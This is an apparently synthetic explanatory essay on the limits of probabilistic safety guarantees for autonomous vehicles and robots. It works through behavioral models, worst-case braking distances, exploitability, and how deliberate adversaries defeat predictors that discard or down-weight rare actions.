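# How adversaries exploit behavioral models by acting improbably

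## Behavioral models and the guarantees built on them

A behavioral model is a fitted probability distribution over what another agent will do next, given the situation. Self-driving cars, drones and other robots use such models to predict the people and vehicles around them, because a machine that planned for every movement a nearby person could physically make would often be unable to move at all. Engineers also use these models to prove that a collision has at most some small probability, provided that the people nearby behave as the model describes. A fitted model gives little or no weight to actions that people seldom take, so someone who wants to cause a collision can violate that assumption by choosing one of them. How much of the safety guarantee still holds in that case depends on how the model's probabilities were obtained and on what else the proof assumes.

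Fitting starts from a record of behavior. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used more than 100,000 miles of driving by over 25 taxi drivers to predict a driver's next turn, route and destination. Current systems use far more data. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), from the self-driving car company Waymo, trained models on 447,000 hours of driving. Each model takes in five seconds of history (positions, speeds, traffic lights, the shape of the road) and generates the next eleven seconds for eight road users at once. It works in small steps, choosing each road user's next displacement from a finite list, much as a language model chooses the next word. Training adjusts the parameters to maximize the likelihood of the record, meaning the probability the model assigns to what the road users did.

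A model's probabilities must sum to one, so giving more to common movements leaves less for uncommon ones, and there may be no data at all on the very uncommon ones. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proves that if an event has probability p per sample, 1/p independent samples will miss it with probability at least e⁻², about 14%. By the same arithmetic, an event that a car meets once per million hours of driving would be absent from a record of 447,000 hours about 64% of the time. A model fitted to a record without the event has no occurrences to count, so its estimate of the event's probability comes from the mathematical form its designers chose.

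### The noisily rational model

A common choice of form is the noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model. It describes people as mostly doing what serves their goals, with occasional mistakes, where costly mistakes are much rarer than cheap ones:

$$P(\text{action}) \propto \exp(\beta \times \text{value of the action})$$

The value measures how good the action is for the person, including what follows from it. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, used the model to fly a small drone around a walking person. In their example, the value falls with the distance the person has to walk, so heading straight for the goal has the highest value. More generally, they assume that designers either learn the values from demonstrations or write them down directly. The number β sets how closely behavior follows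 value. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β approaches infinity the probability that they pick the best action approaches 1.

Suppose a driver on a clear highway can hold speed (value 0), ease off (value −1), or brake to a standstill (value −10, because it wastes time and risks a crash from behind).

| Action | Value | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0 | 33% | 73% | 88% |
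| Ease off | −1 | 33% | 27% | 12% |
| Brake to a standstill | −10 | 33% | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 550 million |

The 1 in 30,000 figure comes from the value −10, the choice of β and the exponential, not from a count of standstills. Doubling β makes the probability about 18,000 times smaller. The model can therefore be accurate about holding speed and easing off, which make up nearly all of the data, while its probability for a standstill is close to arbitrary.

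*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies the exponential with a maximum-entropy argument. It considers a person who settles for an average reward slightly below the best available. Of the many distributions with that average, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, so it adds no assumption beyond the average. This seems a good reason to use the model for people who pursue the modeled reward and sometimes fall short. The argument doesn't extend to people with other goals, because the derivation takes the reward as given.

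The model has critics on other grounds too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that it is only one plausible account of noisy choice. Bobu and Scobee (2020), in *LESS is More*, object that it comes from econometrics, where people choose among separate options, whereas human movements form a continuum. Their model, which accounts for the distances between trajectories, explained people's behavior better in a user study. These criticisms concern how best to fit people with ordinary goals, and a better fit would not settle what to do about the standstill.

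### What a safety proof consists of

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches in which an AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, and they divide the work among three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Given a state and an action, it returns one or more probability distributions over what happens next.
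- The safety specification defines what counts as acceptable. Formally, it assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the system's policy together with the world model, for instance the probability that no collision occurs.
- The verifier is an algorithm that computes or bounds that number, ideally with a proof that others can check.

In their self-driving example, the world model includes behavior models of the other agents in the scene, and they expect some of its parts to come from data. A behavioral model is therefore one of the proof's premises. The verifier establishes that the specification holds *relative to the world model*, and it has no other information about the road. If real drivers depart from the behavioral model, the car can crash even though the proof is mathematically valid.

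Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this dependence but reply that any strategy for safe AI rests on some assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also suggest two ways to allow for error. The first uses an error rate. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved over n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 100,000 and a thousand steps, that gives 99%. But this bound requires a value for ε, and an estimate from ordinary traffic carries over only if departures from the model stay as rare as they were in that traffic. The second needs no such rate, because the world model can represent a person by a *set* of possible behaviors, and the verifier must then check the specification against every one of them.

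Better prediction alone will not stop adversaries from exploiting a model by acting improbably. Yu (2026) reviews 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and concludes that predictive accuracy is not enough to infer that a world model is safe. A mistake about an action that almost never occurs in the test data barely changes average accuracy. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for learned models that are both predictive and open to formal analysis. That would make it easier to see a model's assumptions about rare actions, though someone would still have to decide what those assumptions should be.

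### Two guarantees for one car following another

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes guaranteed safety as covering both systems certain to meet their specification and systems that meet it with a guaranteed probability. These two kinds of guarantee differ greatly in car following.

A **probabilistic guarantee** is a proof that harm has probability at most δ if other agents act as the behavioral model describes. *Microsimulation of Energy and Flow Effects from Optimal Automated Driving* (Ard, Dollar and colleagues, 2019) presents a cruise controller designed along these lines. The controller treats the lead car's acceleration as normally distributed around its current value, projects the car's position forward, and plans to keep a minimum gap with a chosen probability. If the predicted acceleration is wrong, the predicted position after t seconds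 is off by ½t² times the error. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 m/s² (an illustrative figure), the position three seconds ahead has a standard deviation of 4.5 m, and 99% confidence requires a margin of about 10.5 m beyond the minimum gap.

Suppose the lead car has been travelling at a steady 30 m/s and then brakes at 8 m/s². After three seconds it is 36 m short of its expected position. This is a deviation of eight standard deviations, which has a probability below one in a quadrillion under the normal distribution. The follower replans at every step and will start to brake as well, so it may not crash, but the 99% figure does not cover this case.

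A **worst-case guarantee** is a proof that no harm occurs whatever other agents do within a stated set of actions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who work at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, give one for car following as part of a model they call Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The stated set contains every braking maneuver up to a fixed limit, and the follower must keep at least this distance:

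$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it might accelerate before responding, b_r is the least it will brake afterwards, and b_f is the most the front car can brake. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. The first three terms give the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last subtracts the distance the front car covers. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) later added a correction for cases where the rear car has the better brakes, because the two cars could collide while braking even if the formula has the rear car stopping behind the front one.

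With both cars at 30 m/s, a response time of half a second, a = 2, b_r = 6 and b_f = 8 m/s², the formula gives 39 m. The formula doesn't use probabilities, so the proof holds whether the lead driver brakes at 8 m/s² out of malice or to avoid a deer. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) states this kind of safe distance as formal theorems, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) likewise defines its safe distance by the lead car's maximum braking.

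The worst-case guarantee also holds only if the front car's behavior stays within the stated set. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the required distance becomes 50 m and the follower is 11 m too close. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state that their proof fails in this situation. With no limit on b_f, the follower would have to treat every car ahead as stationary and leave 95 m in this example, which they reject as incompatible with normal traffic. They want regulators to set the limit. Koopman and colleagues note that most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but that upgraded brakes or tires can raise a car's braking ability, so any particular limit may hold most of the time but not always. They warn that calling a bound "worst" when it is only probably true "simply buries the problem". They seem right, because choosing a limit on the grounds that drivers rarely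 exceed it makes the guarantee depend on a behavioral model again.

Some designs combine both kinds of guarantee. Fisac and colleagues put a worst-case bound on how far their drone can stray from its planned path, even in wind, but for the walking person they use a probabilistic prediction and a 1% threshold on the probability of collision.

### Three treatments of a rare action

A rare action is one that the behavioral model assigns very low or zero probability. This happens in three ways, and the differences matter when someone takes the action on purpose.

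The Boltzmann model gives every action on its list some probability, however small. Learned traffic models can get a similar effect from label smoothing, a training technique that moves a little probability from the recorded movement to all the others. *TrajTok* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version, which spreads a fixed share evenly. With the paper's share of 10% and list of 8,040 vehicle movements, each alternative gets a training target of about 1 in 80,000. The paper's own version gives more to movements close to the recorded one, so that a movement ten times as far away gets a hundredth as much. An abrupt swerve that is far from the recorded movement therefore gets very little.

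A small weight keeps the action in the calculation but usually does not change the outcome. Suppose a plan ends in a crash only if the car ahead brakes to a standstill. In the example with β = 1, the plan's crash probability is 1 in 30,000. This is 1/300 of a 1% threshold, so the planner accepts the plan.

Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, keep every action whose probability reaches a threshold, treat those actions as equally likely, and exclude the rest. They do this so that the predictions no longer depend on exact probabilities, which may be wrong. The result resembles a worst-case guarantee for the actions they keep, but it does not cover an action even slightly below the threshold.

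A behavioral model may omit an action from its list of possibilities before any fitting begins. The person in Fisac and colleagues' example can only stand still or walk at about 1 m/s, so the model excludes running. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021) simulates a car following another with high-probability safety, and truncates the front car's random acceleration at 7 m/s² in either direction, so that car can never brake harder. Building the list from data can also omit actions. Zhang and colleagues observe that recorded movements cover a smaller range than the possible ones, and that a widely used method of building the list from recordings can never reach beyond them. Their remedy adds unrecorded movements that are close to many recorded ones. It also deletes isolated recorded movements as probable noise, which is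 sensible for cleaning data but could remove a real and very unusual maneuver.

Allowing for uncertainty in the probabilities helps only partly against adversaries who act improbably. In *Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior*, Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues verified properties of a driver model whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within certain sets. Unless such a set is very wide, it allows an unlikely action to be only somewhat more likely, and it cannot account for an action the model leaves out.

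A low weight on the standstill may be reasonable for ordinary drivers, because they seldom have cause to stop dead on a clear highway. But this may not hold if the driver ahead knows which actions the model gives low weight and chooses one of them for that reason.

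## Why a low probability does not restrain someone who chooses

A behavioral model's probability for an action is an estimate of how often people take it. A deliberate adversary, meaning an agent that chooses its action because it expects the action to cause harm or make the system fail, can take that action every time. The argument that a probabilistic guarantee gives no protection against such an agent has three premises and a conclusion:

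1. The guarantee limits the probability that the behavioral model gives to the failure set, which contains the actions or action sequences of another agent that lead to harm, given how the protected system responds. This probability is at most δ.
2. The failure set is not empty.
3. A deliberate adversary can find an action in the failure set and carry it out.
4. Therefore, in an encounter with a deliberate adversary, harm has a probability close to 1, however small δ is.

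The conclusion concerns a single encounter with an adversary. Averaged over all traffic, the rate of harm also depends on how common adversaries are.

### What the guarantee limits

The first premise follows from the definition of a probabilistic guarantee, though engineers seldom state it. Forghani, McNew and colleagues do so in *Design of driver-assist systems under probabilistic safety specifications near stop signs*. Their system brakes automatically for a driver following another car toward a stop sign, speed bump or intersection. They describe it as safe with probability P, provided that the cars around it avoid the 1 − P tail of their behavior distribution.

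In their model, the front car's acceleration depends on its speed, its distance from the stop sign and a normally distributed random term d, which stays constant during each approach. Lower values of d mean harder braking, which always leaves the front car closer to the follower. The system therefore has to check only the value that d falls below with probability 1 − P, and it checks nothing lower. It simulates both cars with that value and with the follower braking as hard as it can, and takes over from the driver if the simulation ends in a collision.

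Forghani and colleagues fitted the model to 125 approaches by one driver in Ann Arbor, Michigan, then ran 5,000 simulated trials against recordings of 41 other drivers, who didn't know about the experiment. The follower avoided a collision in 92.9% of trials with P set to 0.9 and in 68.1% with P set to 0.7. These results are good evidence that the model carries over to other ordinary drivers, but they aren't evidence about someone who deliberately brakes harder than the checked value, because that person is in the excluded tail on every approach. The bounded version of the system, which they tested for comparison, might not cover such a person either. Its limits were the smallest and largest values of d in the 125 recordings, so the worst case it considered was the hardest braking recorded from that one driver.

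McDermott, Kim and Froscher (2003), at the US Naval Research Laboratory, observe that specialists in fault tolerance model faults as independent random events, while specialists in security model them as dependent events caused by an intruder. Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard calculation for redundancy, in which two components that fail independently, each with probability at most 1/n, both fail with probability at most 1/n². If an intruder can attack both components at once, their failures are no longer independent, and the 1/n² bound is no longer justified.

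Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, describe a bank fraud with the same structure. A large British bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip but did not link it to the account number. A thief with a card-encoding machine wrote someone else's account number onto his card and withdrew their money with his own PIN. Random damage to a strip would almost never produce another customer's valid account number while leaving the PIN intact, but the thief could produce this combination at will, and he taught others to do it.

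### How far behavior can depart from the model

A probabilistic guarantee can survive some departure from the behavioral model. Let p be the model's distribution over the other agent's actions, let q be the distribution that the agent really follows, and let F be the failure set. If no action is more than M times as likely under q as under p, then

$$q(F) = \sum_{a \in F} q(a) \;\le\; M \sum_{a \in F} p(a) \;=\; M\,p(F) \;\le\; M\delta$$

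If δ = 0.001 and a change in the weather makes every kind of hard braking up to ten times as common, the limit on harm rises from 0.1% to 1%, which is still informative.

An agent who always picks one particular action a* from the failure set has q(a*) = 1, so M must be at least 1/p(a*). The model gives the whole failure set a probability of at most δ, so p(a*) is also at most δ and M is at least 1/δ. The bound Mδ is then at least 1, which makes it useless because no probability exceeds 1. If the model gives a* zero probability, no finite M works. Tightening the guarantee doesn't help, because cutting δ by a factor of a thousand raises the lower bound on M by the same factor.

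An adversary who varies the attack gets the same result, because any q that puts all its probability on F has q(F) = 1, which requires M to be at least 1/p(F). Information theorists call the logarithm of the smallest valid M the Rényi divergence of order infinity. *Rényi Divergence and Majorization* (2010) expresses it as the logarithm of the largest value of q(A)/p(A) over all events A, and F is one such event. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) gives the equivalent formula for single outcomes.

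Other measures of the departure have the same problem. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) trains a driving policy against adversarial traffic and then bounds its expected cost in real traffic. The bound adds a margin proportional to the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, an average measure of how far the adversarial behavior lies from a reference model. With an illustrative maximum cost of 1 per step and discount factor of 0.9, total cost cannot exceed 10. But if the adversarial traffic always picks an action to which the reference model assigns probability 0.001, the divergence is about 6.9 and the margin is about 330. The bound is therefore informative only when the adversarial behavior is very similar to the reference model's.

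Conformal prediction does not assume a particular shape for the distribution. It measures a predictor's errors on held-out recordings and draws a region around each new prediction large enough to have contained, say, 99% of them. This works only if new behavior comes from the same source as the recordings. *When Environments Shift* (2026) notes that planners cannot just reuse old recordings when traffic density, visibility or social norms change. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) enlarges the region to account for people reacting to a robot's new policy, assuming a limit on how far their paths can shift in response. That assumption seems reasonable for pedestrians, but an adversary has no reason to stay within the limit unless exceeding it is physically impossible.

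### A braking example

One car follows another, both travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). If the leader brakes, the follower brakes at 6 m/s² half a second later. In the follower's behavioral model, the leader's braking rate is normally distributed, with a mean of 3 m/s² and a standard deviation of 1 m/s². These numbers are illustrative.

If the follower holds its speed until it responds, the safe-distance formula of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gives the gap it needs behind a leader who brakes at rate b:

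$$43.3 - \frac{200}{b} \text{ meters}$$

The gap grows as the designer asks the guarantee to cover more of the modeled behavior:

| Share of modeled braking covered | Hardest braking covered | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5.3 m/s² | 5.8 m |
| 99.9% | 6.1 m/s² | 10.5 m |
| 99.9999% | 7.8 m/s² | 17.5 m |
| 99.9999999% | 9.0 m/s² | 21.1 m |

Suppose the designer chooses 99.9%, and the follower keeps a gap of 10.5 m. A leader who wants a crash brakes at 9 m/s². The model gives braking this hard or harder a probability of about 1 in a billion. The follower starts to brake after half a second, as designed, and hits the leader 1.9 seconds after the leader began braking, at a closing speed of 8.7 m/s (31 km/h). This leader makes such braking about a billion times as likely as the model predicts, so the limit Mδ is about a million.

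The example also shows why the failure set is usually not empty. A planner that optimizes for progress keeps the smallest gap its guarantee permits, just as the system built by Forghani and colleagues intervenes as late as it can. At 10.5 m, the failure set contains every braking rate above 6.1 m/s², and its probability under the model is exactly the 0.1% that the designer allowed. A planner that uses its full allowance must leave some action in the failure set.

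A planner can leave a gap so large that the failure set contains nothing a real car can do. At a gap of 21.1 m, a leader who can brake at no more than 9 m/s² cannot cause a collision by braking, so the words "however small δ is" in the conclusion need a qualification. But this gap is safe because it covers the leader's physical limit, and the small δ led to it only because of the standard deviation in this model. With a smaller standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², the same δ of 1 in a billion covers braking only up to 6 m/s². The guarantee then requires a gap of only 10 m, and a leader who brakes at 9 m/s² causes a collision at a closing speed of about 8.6 m/s.

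### Finding the action and carrying it out

An adversary has an easier task than a safety engineer, which supports the third premise. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes among finding a single failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. An adversary needs only one failure, whereas an engineer giving a probabilistic guarantee needs an accurate bound on the probability, which is hard to obtain when failures are very rare.

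Engineers already automate the search for failures. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee (2018) used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to look for the most likely path to failure in a simulator. The method needs no knowledge of the system's internal workings, and Lee used it to find near mid-air collisions involving a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system. An adversary could search for unlikely failures too, and so would have more to choose from.

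Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, explain why a system with a fixed policy is a convenient target. Once one player's policy stops changing, the other faces an ordinary single-agent problem and can apply standard learning and search methods. They trained their own version of AlphaZero, a strong game-playing system, and their program learned to exploit it this way. The program had access to its opponent's policy during the search, which many real adversaries would lack. Still, developers can't be confident that they will find a weakness first, since an adversary may be better at finding dangerous inputs than the people who tested the system, as Dalrymple and colleagues note. Some attacks also need no search. Most drivers, for example, could guess that braking hard in front of a close follower might cause a crash.

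The improbable action can be harder to carry out, and a driver who stages a collision may be hurt in it. Some safety calculations depend on that risk deterring drivers. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) assumes that other drivers act to preserve themselves, an assumption it attributes to the wider literature. In its example, another car's deviation from its expected path has a standard deviation of 5 m, with 4 m from the driver's deliberate control and 3 m from noise (4² + 3² = 5²). The safety margin is 15 m. If the driver steers 8 m away from danger, noise must carry the car 23 m to breach the margin, which has a probability of at most 0.9% by the paper's formula.

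The limit depends heavily on the direction of the 8 m. If the driver steers 8 m toward danger, 7 m of noise is enough to reach it, and the same formula gives a limit of about 9%. A driver who steers 15 m toward danger reaches it without any noise.

An adversary may fail. If an adversary finds and carries out an action in the failure set with probability s, the probability of harm is at least s. For an attack that requires precise timing or risks the attacker's life, s could be well below 1. But s depends on the adversary's skill, information and willingness to be hurt, and δ measures none of these.

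### Exploitability

Exploitability is how much worse the system does against its most damaging opponent than against the behavioral model. Write u(π, p) for the average payoff of the system's policy π when others behave as the model p describes, and u(π, q) for its payoff when they follow some other behavior q. Then

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = u(\pi, p) - \min_q u(\pi, q)$$

We can score each encounter −1 if it ends in harm and 0 otherwise. A policy that guarantees a probability of harm of at most δ under the model then scores at least −δ on average against the model. If some opponent can always cause harm, the policy scores −1 against that opponent, so its exploitability is at least 1 − δ.

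Game theorists measure from a different starting point. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the value of the game is the average payoff that a player can secure against any opponent by playing optimally. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines exploitability as this value minus the strategy's worst-case payoff, and Timbers and colleagues use the same definition. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) also measures a strategy's *gain* against a model from the value of the game. Exploitability as defined above is therefore the gain plus the game-theoretic exploitability:

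$$u(\pi, p) - \min_q u(\pi, q) = \underbrace{u(\pi, p) - v}_{\text{gain}} + \underbrace{v - \min_q u(\pi, q)}_{\text{game-theoretic exploitability}}$$

where v is the value of the game.

In poker, both the gain from exploiting a model and the resulting exploitability can be large. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) modeled several poker programs by counting their choices, typically over 5 million hands, and computed a close to optimal response to each model. The strategy built against a weak program called A60 won 2,170 millibets per hand from A60 (a millibet is a thousandth of a small bet). It lost 701 per hand to another program, A80, which was not designed to exploit it. The value of the game is zero when players alternate seats, so the gain was 2,170 and the game-theoretic exploitability was at least 701.

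They reduced this weakness by computing strategies against an opponent who follows the model on only a fixed share of hands and can do anything on the rest. The version for A60 still won 582 from that program and lost at most 45 to any of the eight programs. This seems a good compromise for a player who may have misjudged the opponent, though results against eight programs do not establish the worst case. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that testing against fixed opponents can favor brittle agents, so it computes an exact worst-case opponent instead.

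In safety problems, what a high exploitability means depends on the baseline it is measured from. In the braking example, a follower who leaves 21.1 m is safe from any leader limited to 9 m/s², so the value of the game is 0. The policy that leaves 10.5 m has a game-theoretic exploitability of 1, and a better policy is available. But some harm is unavoidable. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that stress testing tends to find scenarios in which the car could not have prevented the failure. If no policy could prevent harm, the value of the game is −1 and every policy has a game-theoretic exploitability of 0, even though harm is certain. Exploitability measured from the behavioral model is still close to 1, which is more useful for deciding how far to trust the guarantee.

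Neither measure captures how hard the attack is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as one that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training it takes to learn the exploit.

### Honest errors about rare behavior

A behavioral model can also be wrong about how often ordinary people do unusual things. This is a serious problem in its own right, though it is easy to confuse with exploitation. In *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) found that almost all existing work allowed a probability of safety violation, δ, of 0.001 or more. At 0.001, a car that renews its guarantee every ten seconds could have a safety violation about every three hours. They estimate that human drivers achieve a δ below 10⁻⁷, and argue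 that safety-critical robots need one below 10⁻⁸.

To see whether current models could support such figures, they used drone recordings of traffic on German highways. They made the test easy by matching every test situation closely to situations in the training data and giving the models each car's eventual lane in advance. Even so, a normal distribution was reasonably accurate only for δ of 0.01 or more. At lower values, the predicted and observed numbers of violations often differed by several orders of magnitude. Mixtures of up to four normal distributions did no better at low δ. The noisily rational model reduced to a normal distribution in this setting, so it had the same errors.

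They also tried quantile regression, which estimates the boundary containing a given share of trajectories without assuming a shape for the distribution, but they had too little data near the boundary. The smallest δ it could estimate accurately was inversely proportional to the amount of data, and reaching 10⁻⁸ would have taken trillions of kilometers of driving. All the cars and trucks in the United States covered about 5 trillion kilometers in 2018. Checking a finished system would also take a lot of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimated that verifying a rate of 10⁻⁹ fatalities per hour would require roughly thirty billion miles.

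More data or a better-chosen distribution would reduce these errors but would still leave an opportunity for an adversary. Suppose that ordinary leaders' braking is normally distributed with a mean of 3 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², and that the follower's model has this exactly right. The 10 m gap then limits collisions with ordinary leaders to 1 in a billion braking events, but a leader who brakes at 9 m/s² still causes a crash. Accuracy can even make the attack easier. A designer who had overestimated the standard deviation at 1 m/s² would have left 21.1 m for the same δ, and correcting the mistake would shorten the gap to 10 m, making the follower vulnerable again.

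Cheng and colleagues propose relying less on learned probabilities and more on contracts, which are explicit rules that other agents must obey. Their example is a rule against misleading others about one's intentions. Under this rule, a driver may not pretend to let a merging car in and then speed up to hit it. For ordinary drivers, this could rule out dangerous behavior without estimating its probability. But a driver who wants to hit the merging car has a reason to break the rule, and a proof that assumes drivers obey it would not cover that driver.

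## Predictors that discard rare actions or learn from what they see

Because a behavioral model can be wrong about a particular person, some engineers have built predictors that depend less on its exact probabilities. One approach uses the probabilities only to separate likely actions from unlikely ones, which it discards. Another observes the person and relies less on the model when the person does something unexpected. Both work well when the person isn't trying to deceive them, such as a pedestrian whose destination is unknown. An adversary can still defeat them by choosing a discarded action or by behaving normally until the robot relies on its model.

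### Keeping only the likely actions

Bansal and colleagues illustrate their predictor with a robot in a room where a person is walking to one of two goals, g₁ or g₂. The robot doesn't know which. For each goal, the person's heading follows a normal distribution around the direction of that goal, with a standard deviation of 45°. If b is the robot's belief that the goal is g₁, heading u has probability

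$$P(u) = b\,P(u \mid g_1) + (1-b)\,P(u \mid g_2)$$

The predictor then works as follows:

1. Keep every heading with P(u) ≥ δ and discard the rest.
2. Move the predicted person a short way along each kept heading, and update b by Bayes' rule as if the robot had seen that movement.
3. Repeat from every resulting combination of position and belief, up to the end of the prediction period.
4. Treat all the positions reached as possible, and plan a path that avoids them.

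(Here δ is a cutoff for single actions, not the limit on harm in a probabilistic guarantee.)

An ordinary Bayesian predictor multiplies probabilities along a path, so a run of moderately unlikely movements soon gets a negligible probability. Bansal and colleagues' method keeps such a run because each movement in it passes the threshold. In one test, the person walked to a third goal midway between the two in the model. The Bayesian predictor gave too little probability to the positions straight ahead, and the robot's plan led to a collision. The threshold predictor kept those positions, and the robot stayed clear. The method also gives some protection against malice, because someone who uses only headings that pass the threshold can't leave the predicted region, however they combine them.

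The method tolerates a wrong prior because the exact value of b matters only when it moves an action across the threshold. Bansal and colleagues state that if every action with probability at least δ for a person with the true goal also has probability at least δ under the robot's current mixture, the predicted region contains every position the person can reach through such actions. Suppose the goals are 90° apart as seen from the person, and δ is 0.2 (per radian, since headings are continuous). Walking straight toward g₂ then stays above the threshold until b exceeds 70%, so a robot that wrongly gives g₁ a 65% probability still allows for that movement.

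The condition assumes that the model contains some goal under which the person's actions are likely, so it does not cover an adversary who picks an action because it is unlikely under the model. Once the robot assigns nearly all probability to the goal g₁, δ = 0.2 keeps headings within about 61° of it, and a person who turns 65° leaves the predicted region. Lowering δ to 0.1 widens the limit to 81°, but the adversary can then turn 85°. Only δ = 0 keeps every heading, and the prediction then becomes the full reachable set, meaning all the states a person could get to in the time available. Bansal and colleagues wanted to avoid this because it makes robots inefficient, though they also warn that too high a threshold makes the prediction overly optimistic. The threshold applies to each heading separately, so the discarded headings may not be rare in total. At δ = 0.2 they make up about 17% of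 the modeled behavior in this example.

An adversary can also change which actions the predictor discards. A person is about 7.4 times as likely to walk straight toward g₁ if g₁ is the goal as if g₂ is, so a single observation of this raises b from 50% to 88%. The probability of walking straight toward g₂ then falls below the threshold, and the predictor discards that action. The prediction still covers a gradual turn, because headings between the two goals pass the threshold and shift the predicted belief back toward g₂. But a person who turns abruptly toward g₂ gets there sooner than the prediction allows.

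### Losing confidence in the model

Fisac and colleagues use the person's behavior to judge the model itself. They treat β, which sets how closely behavior follows value in the noisily rational model, as a measure of how well the model explains the person in front of the drone. The drone keeps a belief over about ten values of β and updates it after each action by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta) = \frac{P(\text{action} \mid \beta)\; b_{\text{old}}(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'} P(\text{action} \mid \beta')\; b_{\text{old}}(\beta')}$$

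An action that fits the model poorly is more probable under low values of β, so belief shifts toward those values. The predicted positions then spread out, and the drone keeps farther away.

The planner rejects any point on a path where the probability of collision at that moment exceeds 1%. It estimates the risk of the whole path as the risk at its most dangerous moment, which Fisac and colleagues acknowledge is optimistic. They rely on frequent replanning to correct underestimates before a collision happens.

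They also assume that the person doesn't react to the drone and expects it to stay out of the way. This assumption is cautious for ordinary pedestrians, since many would step aside and the drone doesn't rely on that. But an adversary does react, because hitting the drone requires watching where it goes and choosing when to strike.

To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated drone. Some walkers had to avoid a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about. There, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance, and it reached its goal sooner than drones with a fixed high or low confidence. When people walked to a goal the drone didn't know about, the three versions were about equally safe, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

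These results support using the method for people who act for reasons the model omits. Such people usually depart from the model for several steps in a row, which gives the drone time to notice. An adversary can wait until the last moment to depart from it. Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues accept in a later journal version, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, that an agent can always move in a way to which the predictor gave too little probability.

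### An adversary who behaves normally first

Suppose that a robot divides its belief between a confident model and an unconfident one. The confident model gives a sudden swerve into the robot's path a probability of 0.001, and the unconfident model gives it 0.1. An ordinary step forward has probability 0.9 under the confident model and 0.5 under the unconfident one. (All these numbers are illustrative.) Each ordinary step is 1.8 times as likely under the confident model, so about eight of them take the robot from even odds to 99% and 1%. The predicted probability of a swerve is then

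$$0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.1 \approx 0.002$$

| Moment | Belief in the unconfident model | Predicted probability of a swerve |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 5% |
| After eight ordinary steps | 1% | 0.2% |
| Just after a swerve | 50% | 5% |

If a path is safe unless the person swerves, a planner with a 1% threshold rejects it at the start but accepts it after eight ordinary steps. If the person then swerves, belief in the unconfident model jumps back to about 50%, because the swerve was 100 times as likely under that model. This update is correct, but it comes too late to guard against the swerve.

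Fraudsters use the same pattern. In *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems*, Salehi-Abari and White simulated a con-man who repeatedly deals honestly a fixed number of times and then cheats once. They tested three well-known methods that online traders could use to rate each other. In one, they set the penalty for cheating at ten times the reward for an honest deal, but a con-man who dealt honestly more than ten times between cheats still ended up with a trustworthy rating. They propose increasing later penalties and slowing the return of trust each time someone cheats.

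Forgiveness is hard to avoid entirely because honest agents also make mistakes. *Trust management for defending on-off attacks* (2015) observes that existing schemes for regaining trust fail to distinguish temporary errors from malice disguised as error. Salehi-Abari and White say they aim to catch repeated cons, not the first. A buyer can survive one bad delivery and learn from it, but a single swerve may be enough to cause a collision.

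### Faster updating and a floor on doubt

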